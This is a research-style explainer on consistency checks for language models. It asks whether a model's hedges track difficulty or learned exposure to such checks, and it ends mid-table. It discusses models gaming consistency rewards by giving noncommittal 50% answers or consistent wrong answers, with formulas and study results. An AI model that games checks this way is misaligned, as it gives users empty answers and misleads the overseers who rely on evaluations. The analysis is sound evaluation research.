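# Do a model's hedges follow question difficulty or exposure to consistency checks?

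## Consistency checks and hedged answers

A consistency check, which some researchers call a coherence check, tests a language model without needing correct answers. The tester asks the model two or more logically related questions and checks whether the answers fit together. For example, a model that puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% should put the chance of a dry day at 30%. If it gives 50% instead, the tester can see that the answers conflict without knowing anything about the weather.

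Noncommittal answers pass many of these tests. A model that answers 50% to both weather questions is consistent but gives no useful information about the weather. So if a developer rewards a model for consistency, the model may learn to hedge on the questions where checks apply, whether or not it is unsure of the answers. Can an observer tell from the pattern of hedges whether a model is hedging because it is unsure or because checks apply?

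### Where answer keys run out

In most tests of language models, a person has written down the right answer or a program can verify it. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) starts from cases where neither is possible. Chess is the clearest example. Game results show that the best engines play far above human level, but humans can't grade an engine's evaluation of a single position because their own evaluations are worse. A forecast about 2035 can't be graded until 2035. Legal decisions are hard to grade because nobody observes some of the relevant outcomes, such as whether a jailed suspect would have reoffended if left free, and because people disagree about the right decision.

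Fluri and colleagues proposed to test the relations between answers instead. Their rule joins two relations. P is a relation between inputs that a human can verify, and Q is a relation that must then hold between the true answers. A model $f$ counts as consistent when its own answers obey the same rule, whichever inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the tester picks:

$$\text{if } P(x_1, \dots, x_n) \text{ holds, then } Q(f(x_1), \dots, f(x_n)) \text{ holds.}$$

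The formula does not include the true answers, so the tester does not need them. In one of their examples, a football team cannot win the World Cup without surviving the group stage (P), so its probability of surviving must be at least as high as its probability of winning (Q). A model that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 tournament therefore had to give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, however good Argentina was.

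### Negation pairs and paraphrase pairs

A negation pair consists of a yes-or-no question and its exact opposite, and the two probabilities must sum to one. Fluri and colleagues use the question "Will over half of the US Senate be women in 2035?" The opposite question is whether women will make up half of the Senate or less. Exactly one of these will turn out true, so a model that answers 0.1 to the original should answer 0.9 to the opposite. The size of a violation is the distance from a sum of one:

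$$|f(q_1) + f(q_2) - 1|.$$

If a model gives an event a probability of 0.1 and its negation 0.9, the violation score is zero. If it gives the negation 0.6 instead, the score is 0.3, and Fluri and colleagues count any score above 0.2 as a strong violation.

A paraphrase pair is two wordings of one question that must get the same answer. Someone might reword the Senate question as whether women will "occupy more than 50% of the seats" by 2035, and the answer should again be 0.1. The violation here is the gap between the highest and lowest answers, so answers of 0.1 and 0.35 give a violation of 0.25.

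Both kinds of pair take some care to build, because Q follows only if P holds. "Will over half of the Senate be men?" is not the exact opposite of the original question because it leaves out an evenly split Senate, so a sensible forecaster's two probabilities could sum to less than one. Paraphrases can also change the meaning. Someone could read "by 2035" as covering a majority that women win in 2031 and lose in 2033, which "in 2035" excludes. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), a study of how models respond to harmless rewording, had human annotators judge whether the questions in about 1,250 paraphrase pairs meant exactly the same thing. Agreement ranged from 92% to 98% depending on the dataset, which is good but leaves a few pairs in every hundred open to dispute.

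In 2023 language models often failed these tests. OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo strongly violated 52.6% of the negation pairs and 30.8% of the paraphrase sets, and its successor GPT-4 violated 10.9% and 12.5%. Both models are long out of date, but small models still fail. For *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?*, Imel and Qi (2026) took 2,304 agent states from a simulation of networks of AI agents that exchange opinions. When they gave the small open model Qwen3-4B a claim and its complement, the two probabilities summed to 1.18 on average, rather than 1. They also built 24 miniature worlds with exactly two possible outcomes each, such as a token that is either red or blue. In these worlds, the three models they tested erred two to ten times as much when a claim was replaced by its complement as when it was paraphrased, so a model can be fairly consistent across paraphrases and still be inconsistent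 on negations.

Other rules follow the same pattern. Fluri and colleagues ran four kinds of check on forecasts, and later work extended the list to ten.

### What follows from a violation, and from a pass

Suppose a model answers 0.1 and 0.6 to the two Senate questions. The true values sum to one, but these answers sum to 0.7, so at least one is wrong. The check doesn't show which. Perhaps 0.1 is right and the other answer should have been 0.9, or 0.6 is right, or both are wrong.

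Some violations are due to randomness, since a model may not give the same reply twice. Fluri and colleagues controlled for this by asking GPT-3.5-turbo the same question four times in identical words. Strong violations occurred in 6% of these tests, compared with about 30% when the four versions were worded differently.

Passing a consistency check is much weaker evidence than failing one, because wrong answers can be consistent with each other. For example, a model might give a statement a probability of 0.7 and its negation 0.3 when the correct values are 0.1 and 0.9. Imel and Qi point to the extreme case of a model that always reports 0.5. It never violates the negation rule, and its Brier loss is always 0.25 (the squared distance between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for true and 0 for false).

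In the 2023 experiments, GPT-3.5-turbo sometimes overlooked the word "not" and answered a negated question with the probability of the original event. The consistency check misses this mistake when the model answers 0.5 to both questions, because the two probabilities still sum to 1. If the model answers 0.1 to both, they sum to 0.2, and the check records a violation of 0.8.

Passing one check is also little evidence that a model will pass another. As a simple substitute for training, Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to work out the opposite question before answering. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and violations of a check based on Bayes' rule rose from 58.8% to 68.6%. The test sets were small (104 paraphrase questions, 51 sets for Bayes' rule), and the researchers claim only slight evidence that improving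 on one check does not necessarily improve consistency in general. Still, developers can train only against the checks they have, and here the score on one check improved without any sign that the model's view of the world had become more coherent.

### Three forms of hedge

A hedge is an answer that avoids commitment. The familiar form is a word or phrase such as "I think", "possibly" or "it is likely that". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, call these epistemic markers.

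When the tester asks for a probability, a hedge is an answer near 0.5. An answer of 0.1 expresses some doubt, but it isn't a hedge in this sense because it commits the model to the event being unlikely, and the model's answer to the negated question can contradict that.

A model can also decline to answer. In an experiment on bail decisions, Fluri and colleagues accepted "undecided" from GPT-3.5-turbo alongside yes and no.

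This definition depends only on what an answer looks like, not on whether the hedge is warranted. For example, a forecaster who gives a fair coin a 0.5 probability of landing heads is hedging, even though 0.5 is correct.

### How to grade decisiveness

Counting hedging words is a crude measure, since "almost certainly" and "possibly" express very different amounts of doubt. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) instead measures a claim's decisiveness, defined as the probability that a reader, judging only from the response, would assign to the claim being true. In the experiments, another language model, Google's Gemini Ultra, acted as the reader.

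They then compare decisiveness with the model's confidence, which they estimate without relying on its hedges. They put the same question to the model 20 more times and count how many of the new answers contradict the original one. Confidence is one minus that share. For a response with a single claim, the faithfulness of the wording is

$$1 - |\text{decisiveness} - \text{confidence}|.$$

Suppose a model says that the economist Mark Bils was born in 1958, and 8 of the 20 new answers give another year. Its confidence is then 0.6. A plain "1958" has a decisiveness near 1, so it scores about 0.6, while "I think 1958, but I'm not sure" scores 1 if readers take it to mean 60%. If all 20 new answers agree that Britney Spears was born in 1981, the model's confidence is 1, and "Possibly in 1981", which a reader might put at 0.5, scores 0.5. The measure therefore penalises both missing and needless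 hedges. But confidence here measures only how consistent the answers are, so a model that repeats the same mistake 20 times counts as fully confident.

Yona and colleagues average the scores evenly over all levels of confidence, so a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence gets about 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, five Gemini and GPT models scored between 0.52 and 0.57, because they answered decisively even when their answers kept changing. Instructions to express uncertainty raised the scores a little. The highest score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on questions about mostly obscure people and things, but the link between wording and confidence was still weak.

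This score excludes refusals, because an answer that makes no claim has no decisiveness to grade. Refusals made up 1% of replies under the ordinary prompt and 10% under a prompt to express uncertainty. Anyone counting a model's hedges therefore has to count refusals separately, or a shift from "possibly" to "I can't say" will look like a drop in hedging.

Later work has improved the grading of hedged wording. *MetaFaith* (2025) repeated the comparison with human ratings on 300 hedged answers and found a correlation of only 0.210 for the 2024 grading set-up. A new prompt and a new judge model raised this to 0.665. The discouraging result held up, with 16 models scoring near or below 0.5 without special instructions. Using a newer judge, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) report a correlation of 0.884 on short answers in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*.

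Confidence is harder to measure. Gani and colleagues estimated it from a model's internal states, from the probabilities it gives to each next word, and from repeated sampling. On one set of expert-level questions, these methods gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B an average confidence of 0.82, 0.61 and 0.70 respectively. A claim that a model hedges more than its confidence warrants may therefore depend on which estimate the researcher uses.

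Hedging words are also weaker evidence because a model does not use them consistently across datasets. Liu and Cohan measured a model's average confidence when it used each marker, such as "probably", on one dataset and used that average to predict its confidence elsewhere. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and by 0.26 on other datasets. For most of the models they tested, the confidence behind a marker also tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate. "Probably" may therefore not express the same doubt in answers to yes-or-no questions as in answers to open-ended ones.

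### A puzzle about where hedges fall

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that a model that hedges on everything gives its users no signal. They also describe a subtler failure, in which a model may learn to hedge based on a surface feature of the question, such as a rare name, rather than its own uncertainty. Training on consistency checks could teach a model to hedge based on another surface feature, whether the question has a clean negation.

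Asked "Was Mark Bils born before 1960?", a model that has gone through such training might reply that this is hard to say, perhaps 50%. Asked on which American television station the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* debuted, it might name a station without qualification. The television question is surely harder, in the sense that more people and more models would get it wrong, because there are a great many stations, while a coin toss answers the birth question correctly half the time. But the birth question is more exposed to consistency checks. A tester can also ask the opposite, whether Bils was born in 1960 or later, and a careless pair of answers will fail to sum to one. A tester can reword the television question, which has no such opposite, but a model that names the same wrong station each time will pass.

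One explanation is that the model is hedging honestly: it is unsure when Bils was born but sure, rightly or wrongly, about the station. If so, it would hedge in the same places even if neither question were exposed to a consistency check.

The other explanation is check-driven hedging. On this account, noncommittal answers to questions like the one about Bils raised the pass rate on consistency checks during training, and the model kept hedging on questions of that form, while nothing similar rewarded a hedge about the station. The model need not have intended to evade anything.

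## Why a hedge can pass a consistency check

A model gains from hedging only if the hedge passes checks that a definite answer might fail. This depends on the tester's rule and on how often the model would contradict itself if it gave definite answers.

### A model that says 50% to everything

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) applies ten rules to language models' forecasts. In the table below, A, B and C are events, $f(A)$ is the model's probability for A, and $f(B \mid A)$ is its probability for B given that A happens. The third column applies each rule to a model that answers 50% to every question. The last column shows how often o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, failed that rule in 200 tests on questions from forecasting websites.

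| Check | Rule | 50% everywhere | o1-mini failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEGATION | $f(A) + f(\text{not } A) = 1$ | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1: passes | 58% |
| PARAPHRASE | $f(A) = f(B)$, where B rewords A | 0.5 = 0.5: passes | 56% |
| CONSEQUENCE | $f(A) \le f(B)$, where A implies B | 0.5 ≤ 0.5: passes | 27% |
| ANDOR | $f(A) + f(B) = f(A \text{ or } B) + f(A \text{ and } B)$ | 1 = 1: passes | 65% |
| AND | $\max(f(A)+f(B)-1,\,0) \le f(A \text{ and } B) \le \min(f(A), f(B))$ | 0 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.5: passes | 24% |
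| OR | $\max(f(A), f(B)) \le f(A \text{ or } B) \le \min(1,\, f(A)+f(B))$ | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 1: passes | 48% |
| EXPEVIDENCE | $f(A) = f(A \mid B)f(B) + f(A \mid \text{not } B)(1 - f(B))$ | 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25: passes | 47% |
| BUT | $f(A \text{ or } B) = f(A) + f(B \text{ but not } A)$ | 0.5 against 1: fails | 60% |
| COND | $f(A)f(B \mid A) = f(A \text{ and } B)$ | 0.25 against 0.5: fails | 41% |
| CONDCOND | $f(A)f(B \mid A)f(C \mid A \text{ and } B) = f(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C)$ | 0.125 against 0.5: fails | 30% |

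The constant answer passes seven checks and fails three. Paleka and colleagues mention only three of these passes (NEGATION, PARAPHRASE and EXPEVIDENCE), but the other four follow from the arithmetic.

A consistency check is hedge-tolerant if a uniform hedge passes it and hedge-penalizing if a uniform hedge fails it. BUT and COND are both hedge-penalizing. Under BUT, the chance of rain on Saturday or Sunday must equal the chance of rain on Saturday plus the chance of rain on Sunday but not Saturday. A model that answers 50% to every question has 50% on one side and 100% on the other. Under COND, the chance of rain on Saturday times the chance of rain on Sunday given rain on Saturday must equal the chance of rain on both days. The same model has 25% on one side and 50% on the other.

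The constant forecaster also does well overall. With each check weighted equally, it fails 30% of the tests, compared with about 46% for o1-mini. Its average violation score, using the metric from Paleka and colleagues, is 0.042, compared with 0.06 for o1-mini. A ranking by consistency alone would therefore put the constant forecaster above o1-mini, even though it gives every question the same probability.

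A slightly more complex hedge passes all ten checks. Suppose a model treats every event as a separate fair coin. It says 50% for rain on each day, 25% for both days, 75% for at least one and 25% for Sunday but not Saturday, and each rule holds exactly. The model has to interpret "and", "or", "not" and "given", but it needs no information about the weather. Paleka and colleagues expect that a forecaster will find it hard to pass many different checks without a consistent picture of the world. Judging by the coin example, this seems to depend on how the tester words the questions. Their AND example asks whether two countries will both adopt AI rules before 2028. The question includes the phrase "both of the following", so a model can multiply the two probabilities without using any information about either country.

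If hedge-tolerant checks can't distinguish an uninformative forecaster from a good one, their scores should correlate less with accuracy. The evidence for this is mixed. Paleka and colleagues compared each check's violation scores with the forecasters' Brier scores on two sets of questions. The correlations were higher for COND (0.92 and 0.71) and CONDCOND (0.78 and 0.75), which penalize hedges, than for NEGATION (0.60 and −0.36), which tolerates them. However, the correlations for AND, which also tolerates hedges, were 0.68 and 0.54, while BUT, which penalizes them, had a correlation of only 0.20 on one of the sets. The researchers tested few forecasters and warn that stronger models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

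### The arbitrage metric on one negation pair

Paleka and colleagues base the violation scores on a betting argument that treats the model's probabilities as market prices. A trader who moves the price of an event from $p_0$ to $p$ collects $\ln(p/p_0)$ if the event happens and $\ln((1-p)/(1-p_0))$ if it doesn't. Either amount may be negative. The violation is the largest profit the trader can guarantee however the events turn out.

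Take a model that gives an event 0.5 and its negation 0.6. The trader's best move is to lower the first price to about 0.4495 and the second to about 0.5505, which sum to one. If the event happens, the trader loses 0.1065 on the first market and gains 0.1166 on the second. If it doesn't happen, the trader gains 0.0962 and loses 0.0861. The profit is about 0.010 in both cases. Writing $a$ for the probability of the event and $b$ for that of its negation, the general formula is

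$$V = -2\ln\left(\sqrt{a(1-b)} + \sqrt{(1-a)\,b}\right).$$

This is zero exactly when $b = 1 - a$, so the trader gains nothing from answers of 0.5 and 0.5, or from 0.1 and 0.9. The inconsistent answers of 0.1 and 0.6 from the Senate example give 0.135. Paleka and colleagues count a test as failed at 0.01 or above, so answers of 0.5 and 0.6 narrowly fail.

The same three steps explain the failures in the table. On BUT, the trader moves the constant forecaster's three prices from 0.5 to 1/3, 1/3 and 2/3 and earns $\ln(32/27)$, or 0.170, in every outcome. The trader earns 0.069 on COND and 0.185 on CONDCOND. These violations are 7 to 18 times the threshold.

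Hedged answers can also be off by more before they fail the check. The pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) both miss a sum of one by 0.1, but the second pair scores 0.057, almost six times as much as the first. For a small miss of $d$ around a probability $p$, the formula gives roughly $d^2/(4p(1-p))$. A model can be off by 0.1 before it fails if it answers near 0.5, but by only 0.06 if it answers near 0.9. This favours hedging if the model's errors are about the same size at every probability. If they are smaller near 0 and 1, as they may well be, the advantage shrinks or disappears.

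### "Exactly one is true" and "not both"

A hedge can pass one of the two common tests of a claim against its negation and fail the other. The first test requires the model's probabilities for the claim and its negation to sum to one. The second only forbids the model from affirming both, so it records a violation when the sum is above one and ignores any sum below one.

Suppose a model answers 0.2 to both questions. The sum is 0.4, which misses the first rule's required sum of 1 by 0.6 but fully satisfies the second rule, which only requires a sum of at most 1. A model that gives the same number to every question must therefore answer close to 0.5 to satisfy the first rule, but can answer anything from 0 to 0.5 to satisfy the second. Refusing to answer avoids the check if the tester drops incomplete pairs, but lowers the model's score if the tester counts them as failures.

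The weaker rule is reasonable in settings where "no" to both sides can be correct. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, use it for logic exercises. They give a model some premises and ask whether a conclusion follows, then whether its negation does. If the premises are that some students study every night and that Maria is a student, neither "Maria studies every night" nor its negation follows.

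The experiment tested four small open models on 204 exercises from FOLIO, each labelled True, False or Uncertain. For each question, it compared the model's probability of answering "yes" with its probability of answering "no". A model counts as committed if its "yes" probability for one side is at least 0.6 and exceeds the other side's by at least 0.1. The last column below is this report's own calculation from the published averages, and shows how the models would score under the sum-to-one rule.

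| Model | Commits on | Mean violation, "not both" | Mean distance from a sum of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 7.4% | 0.025 | about 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 30.9% | 0.166 | 0.66 |
| Phi-2 | 41.7% | 0.195 | 0.23 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 79.4% | 0.698 | 0.70 |

Qwen2.5-3B does best under the "not both" rule and worst under the sum-to-one rule, but the latter would be unfair here. Mohammad and Hasan count 62 of the 204 items as Uncertain. A perfect reasoner would answer "no" to both sides of those 62, so it would miss a sum of one by 0.30 on average across all 204 items, a larger average miss than Phi-2's.

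By that count, Qwen2.5-3B is also far from a perfect reasoner. About 30% of the items are truly undetermined, so a perfect reasoner would commit to an answer on about 70%, but the model did so on only 7.4%. It withheld a verdict on 94% of the True items, 92% of the False ones and 97% of the Uncertain ones, so whether it committed had almost nothing to do with whether the premises determined the answer. It was right on 80% of the roughly 15 items where it did commit.

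Mohammad and Hasan describe this as systematic evasion, which goes further than their data support. They did not train any model on the check, so the check can't have taught Qwen2.5-3B to avoid committing to an answer. A weak model may be uncertain even about exercises that have a definite answer. It may also be biased towards "no". Qwen2.5-3B's "yes" probabilities for the two sides sum to only 0.115 on average, which taken literally means rejecting both conclusions with some confidence.

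The trade-off between coherence and commitment that they plot also follows partly from how they define the two scores. Their commitment score is the sum of the two "yes" probabilities, and their violation score is that sum minus one, or zero if the sum is below one, so every point must fall on the same bent line, whatever the models do. The commitment score also can't distinguish a decisive pair such as 0.95 and 0.05 from a hedge of 0.5 and 0.5, because both sum to one, so the share of committed answers is the more useful measure.

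Some of the figures also conflict. The breakdown by label implies that Qwen2.5-3B committed on about 5.9% of items, not 7.4%. The paper gives the model's mean violation as 0.025, but the mean can be at most 0.016 if, as reported, 6.4% of items had a violation and the largest was 0.245. Neither correction changes the ranking. The study gives a clear example of a model that looks coherent because it rarely affirms anything, but it doesn't show how the model came to be that way.

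### When a hedge pays

Passing a check is worth something only compared with the alternative. Suppose a developer rewards a model with one point whenever its answers to two paraphrases agree. If the model commits, it says yes with probability $s$ and no with probability $1-s$, independently on each paraphrase. It passes if it says yes twice or no twice:

$$\Pr(\text{pass}) = s^2 + (1-s)^2.$$

If a hedge is sure to pass, then hedging raises the pass rate by whatever is missing from one:

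$$1 - s^2 - (1-s)^2 = 2s(1-s).$$

At $s = 0.99$ the gain is only 0.02, because the model's answers would nearly always have matched anyway. The gain is 0.18 at $s = 0.9$ and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at $s = 0.5$.

Hedging normally has a cost too, since users and human raters tend to want an answer. If the cost is $c$ points per pair, hedging pays when $2s(1-s) > c$, which means when $s$ lies between

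$$\frac{1 - \sqrt{1-2c}}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{1 + \sqrt{1-2c}}{2}.$$

For a penalty of $c = 0.15$, the limits are about 0.08 and 0.92, so the model does best to commit when it would say yes less than 8% or more than 92% of the time, and to hedge in between. If the penalty is 0.5 or more, hedging never helps.

None of these formulas depends on whether the model's answer is correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer 99 times out of 100 gains almost nothing from a hedge, just like a model that is reliably right. The gain also depends on the independence assumption. If a model's slips on the two paraphrases have a positive correlation $\rho$, the gain shrinks to $2s(1-s)(1-\rho)$. At $\rho = 1$, the two answers always agree, so a hedge gains nothing.

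Negation can reverse the pattern. Suppose a model overlooks the word "not" and says yes with probability $s$ to both a claim and its opposite. It passes only when its two answers differ, which has probability $2s(1-s)$. At $s = 0.99$ that is 2%, so a hedge gains 0.98. Hedging lets this model avoid contradicting itself, even though it isn't uncertain about the answer.

Apart from such misreadings, the incentive to hedge is strongest where the model is most uncertain. Honest hedging also rises with uncertainty, so the two explanations are harder to tell apart if we look only at questions exposed to checks. Suppose a model would say that Mark Bils was born before 1960 in 60% of its replies. A hedge then gains 0.48 if a tester compares two versions of the question, well over the 0.15 penalty for hedging. Suppose the model is equally uncertain between two television stations for *To Serve and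 Protect*, but no check ever covers that question. A hedge there gains nothing and still loses 0.15, so naming a station earns more reward. Check-driven hedging should therefore rise with uncertainty only on exposed questions, while honest hedging should rise with it on both exposed and unexposed ones.

### What happens when someone optimizes for consistency

The derivation shows what a reward favours, but not what a model will learn. Paleka and colleagues partly addressed that question with ArbitrageForecaster, which makes a model's forecasts more consistent without training it. The program writes the negation of a question, gets both probabilities from the base model, calculates the prices that the trader would set, and returns the new price for the original question. The Senate answers of 0.1 and 0.6 would become 0.21 and 0.79.

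If the base model overlooks "not" and answers 0.9 to both questions, the formula returns 0.5 for each, replacing a contradiction with a hedge. This reduces the average Brier loss from 0.41 to 0.25, since exactly one of the two statements must be true. If the model understood the negation and answered 0.9 and 0.1, it would do much better, assuming its first answer was sound, but its consistency score would be no better than with the hedge.

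Paleka and colleagues ran the program on GPT-4o-mini, feeding the program's output back into it up to four times. Consistency improved on the checks they optimized, most on NEGATION and least on EXPEVIDENCE. Optimizing NEGATION and PARAPHRASE together improved both. Other checks and forecasting accuracy did not reliably improve. Because of high costs, they used only one base model and optimized only three checks, all of them hedge-tolerant. The result fits a drift towards hedging, but it fits other kinds of overfitting just as well. They conclude that a model in training could exploit the metric, and they suggest drawing checks at random for each question or having an adversary search for checks the model will fail.

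*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a clearer case, from actual training. Dragonevskiy fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Four control runs trained it only to answer factual questions correctly. Four other runs used the same facts but added a penalty equal to the profit a trader could make by betting against the model's answers. The trader bet on pairs made up of a claim and its negation, and on pairs that put the same claim in two formats, a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. If the model answered 0.5 to both questions in a pair, the trader could make no profit on either kind.

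The penalty made the model more consistent on new material, as intended. The median negation violation was 0.331 in the control runs and 0.003 in the penalized ones. However, two of the four penalized runs became consistent by losing accuracy, which fell to the level of guessing on questions that required chaining two comparisons. This collapse wasn't inevitable, since another run kept 97.5% accuracy on those questions and was about as consistent as the rest. Dragonevskiy found one form of collapse in which every probability was 0.5, and another in which the answers were extreme and agreed with one another but no longer matched the facts. Because only the first form is hedging, the collapse of half the runs doesn't mean that half learned to hedge.

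A second experiment added a calibration term, which penalizes the squared distance between the model's probability and the truth on the statements that the trader bets on. Eight of ten runs now met the stability standard. One narrowly missed it, with 84.0% accuracy on the chained questions against a required 85%, and one got clearly worse. Average accuracy on new facts was 84.8%, slightly above the control runs' 83.2%, and the median negation violation fell to 0.0015.

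The calibration term may not explain the whole recovery, because Dragonevskiy changed other things at the same time. The main runs used a consistency penalty only 0.3 times as strong as before. Four runs at the original strength also did well, so the weaker penalty probably wasn't essential. But every run now saved a version of the model every 200 steps and kept the one with the best mix of accuracy and consistency. That selection would tend to discard a collapsed model with or without the new term.

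The remedy also needs answer keys for some of the checked statements, though consistency checks are meant to work without them. With the same settings on a 7-billion-parameter model, one run in four collapsed to 51.3% accuracy on factual questions. Four more runs with adjusted settings did not collapse, but there were only two runs per setting. The paper is a single-author preprint without outside peer review, and its statements come from templates. It shows that training on hedge-tolerant checks can produce uninformative answers, but a handful of small runs can't show how often this happens.

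How much a model hedges does respond strongly to its reward in larger experiments, although these used answer keys instead of consistency checks. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, propose a method called Reinforced Hesitation. The model earns 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. If it is right with probability $p$, an answer earns $p - \lambda(1-p)$ on average, so answering pays only when

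$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

With a penalty of 1 the threshold is 50%, and with a penalty of 10 it is about 91%.

The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. Without a penalty, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it abstained on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, and errors fell below 2%. On school competition mathematics with a larger model, increasing the penalty from 0 to 10 raised abstention from nearly zero to 34% and cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%.

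In the puzzle runs, the model trained at a penalty of 10 abstained on 97% of even the easy puzzles around step 80, but on only 10% by step 300. The model trained at a penalty of 20 ended up abstaining on everything and so earned zero. When Mohamadi and colleagues scored the first model with a penalty of 20, it averaged 0.559 points. This matters for check-driven hedging because it shows that training can get stuck on a blanket hedge even when selective answers would earn more.

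Telling a model about penalties had much less effect than training with them. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 then-leading models that a wrong answer carried a penalty of up to 100 points, but the models still typically abstained less than 1% of the time.

These rewards made hedging follow difficulty because they compared each answer with the truth. A consistency reward compares the model's answers only with each other. Both can teach a model to say "I don't know", but a consistency reward doesn't penalize a wrong answer that the model gives every time.

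### Consistent but confidently wrong

Instead of hedging, a model can avoid contradicting itself by picking one answer and sticking to it. In the paraphrase example, going from $s = 0.9$ to $s = 1$ raises the pass rate by 0.18, the same increase a hedge gives, without the downside of hedging. A model that answers 0 to every question would satisfy nine of the ten rules in the table, failing only NEGATION, and a model that consistently describes an imaginary world would satisfy all ten.

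Majority-vote training is one example. The developer samples several answers to the same question and rewards those that match the most common one, whether or not it is right. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, tried this with 1,024 training problems. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single output that maximized agreement, which made it consistent but not cautious. Only models with extra mathematical pretraining improved.

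Majority-vote training seems less harmful in short runs. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) compared majority-vote rewards with correct-answer rewards over 20 training steps on mathematics problems. Each step combined 256 problems, and the wrong votes pushed the model in unrelated directions, so their effects largely cancelled out. The average update pointed in almost exactly the same direction as it would have with correct labels. Training on correct labels still gave better results, with the model's majority answer right on 84.5% of test problems, compared with 77.2% after majority-vote training and 74.7% before training.

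The errors stop cancelling when they have something in common. Wilson and colleagues corrupted about 20% of the labels. When they picked those labels at random, the direction of the update hardly changed. When they picked them by a rule based on response length, the update's similarity to the correct direction fell from about 1 to 0.29. They expect majority voting to fail on widely shared misconceptions, or when training returns to the same problems until the errors build up.

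The hedge "Hard to say, perhaps 50%" fits almost any question, so a reward that accepts it would push the model toward the same answer on many questions. If Wilson and colleagues' analysis of majority votes also applies to consistency checks, those pushes would add up instead of cancelling out.

The pass rate for a committed answer, $s^2 + (1-s)^2$, has a slope of $4s - 2$. This creates a clear push towards certainty at $s = 0.9$ but none at $s = 0.5$, where a hedge also gains the most. So a model that already leans towards one answer will probably give that answer more consistently, whether or not it is right, while an evenly split model is more likely to hedge. Even then, the split is unstable, because a small lean in either direction creates a push to make it larger.

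The set-up also affects whether a model hedges or makes confident mistakes. Confident mistakes are more likely when the model must name an answer, when the reward compares repeated replies to one question, or when hedging carries a large penalty. Majority voting usually meets the first two conditions, and it rewards "I don't know" only if that is already the most common reply. Hedges are more likely when the check accepts them, when the penalty for them is small, and when the model struggles to keep its answers consistent across different questions, such as a claim and its negation. Dragonevskiy's runs used checks of this kind and still produced both results, so these conditions make a result more likely but don't guarantee it.

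## What exposes a question to a check

A hedge gains nothing on a question that no check covers. Exposure measures how likely a check is to cover a question and how sharply that check would catch a wrong commitment. For a question $q$, let $\pi_k(q)$ be the chance that check $k$ tests $q$ when $q$ comes up in training. Let $\sigma_k(q)$ be the sharpness of the check, meaning the chance of a violation if the model commits to a wrong answer on $q$ but answers the related questions correctly. Exposure is then

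$$E(q) = \sum_k \pi_k(q)\,\sigma_k(q).$$

Sharpness is 1 for a negation pair or a paraphrase pair with definite answers, because if one answer is right and the other wrong, they always conflict. Other checks are less sharp. A tester could ask which station *To Serve and Protect* did not debut on, but the answer only has to differ from the answer to the original question. Almost any wrong station passes, so the sharpness is close to zero.

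### Four things "exposed" could mean

In the weakest sense, a question is exposed to a check if another question is logically related to it. This is true of almost every question, since any claim a model makes has a negation, including the claim that a series debuted on a certain station. Exposure in this sense hardly varies between questions, so it can't explain why a model hedges about Mark Bils and not about the station.

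A logically related question may be hard to write without changing the meaning. This difficulty varies between questions and limits what a developer can test. But how easy a question is to negate has no effect on a model unless someone actually negates it.

Exposure can also mean that the training process tested this question or others of its kind. The kind matters more, since a model may never see the same question twice. In Dragonevskiy's runs, consistency on negation pairs carried over to new statements and, with the calibration term, to chains such as "A is higher than B, B is higher than C, so A is higher than C", which no run had trained on. The average violation on these chains fell from 0.0036 in the original model to 0.0015. In the earlier runs without that term, "and" statements, which were also untrained, didn't improve beyond noise. Dragonevskiy concludes that the effect depends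 on vocabulary rather than logical pattern. If that holds for hedging, questions of the same kind could be questions about heights rather than questions with a negation.

Finally, a question's wording may let a model recognize that a test is likely. Dragonevskiy had a small network divide its bets among four genuine pairs and four decoys, whose claimed logical relation was false. Its only inputs were the model's probabilities and surface features such as negation words and shared vocabulary. It learned to put 75% of its bets on the genuine pairs, up from about 50%. Surface features therefore seem to carry some information about what a tester can check, although this network had both halves of each pair and a model answering a question has only one.

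A model can learn to hedge on questions exposed to consistency checks only if training includes those checks, because otherwise no reward favours the hedge. The tested questions must also be worded differently from the untested ones, or the model would learn to hedge everywhere or nowhere. The difference could be as simple as a yes-or-no question with a date in it, and the model need not have any concept of a test. A model that did infer that a question was a consistency check might also hedge on kinds of question that training never covered, but that stronger claim would need its own evidence.

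Honest hedging depends only on the model's uncertainty, not on any of the four conditions. Hedges could still be more common on questions for which a check can be written, if the model happens to be less sure about those.

### Five awkward questions

The table gives the negation and the paraphrase that a hurried tester might write.

| Question | Negation | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Is 9,991 prime? | Is 9,991 not prime? | Is 9,991 divisible only by 1 and itself? |
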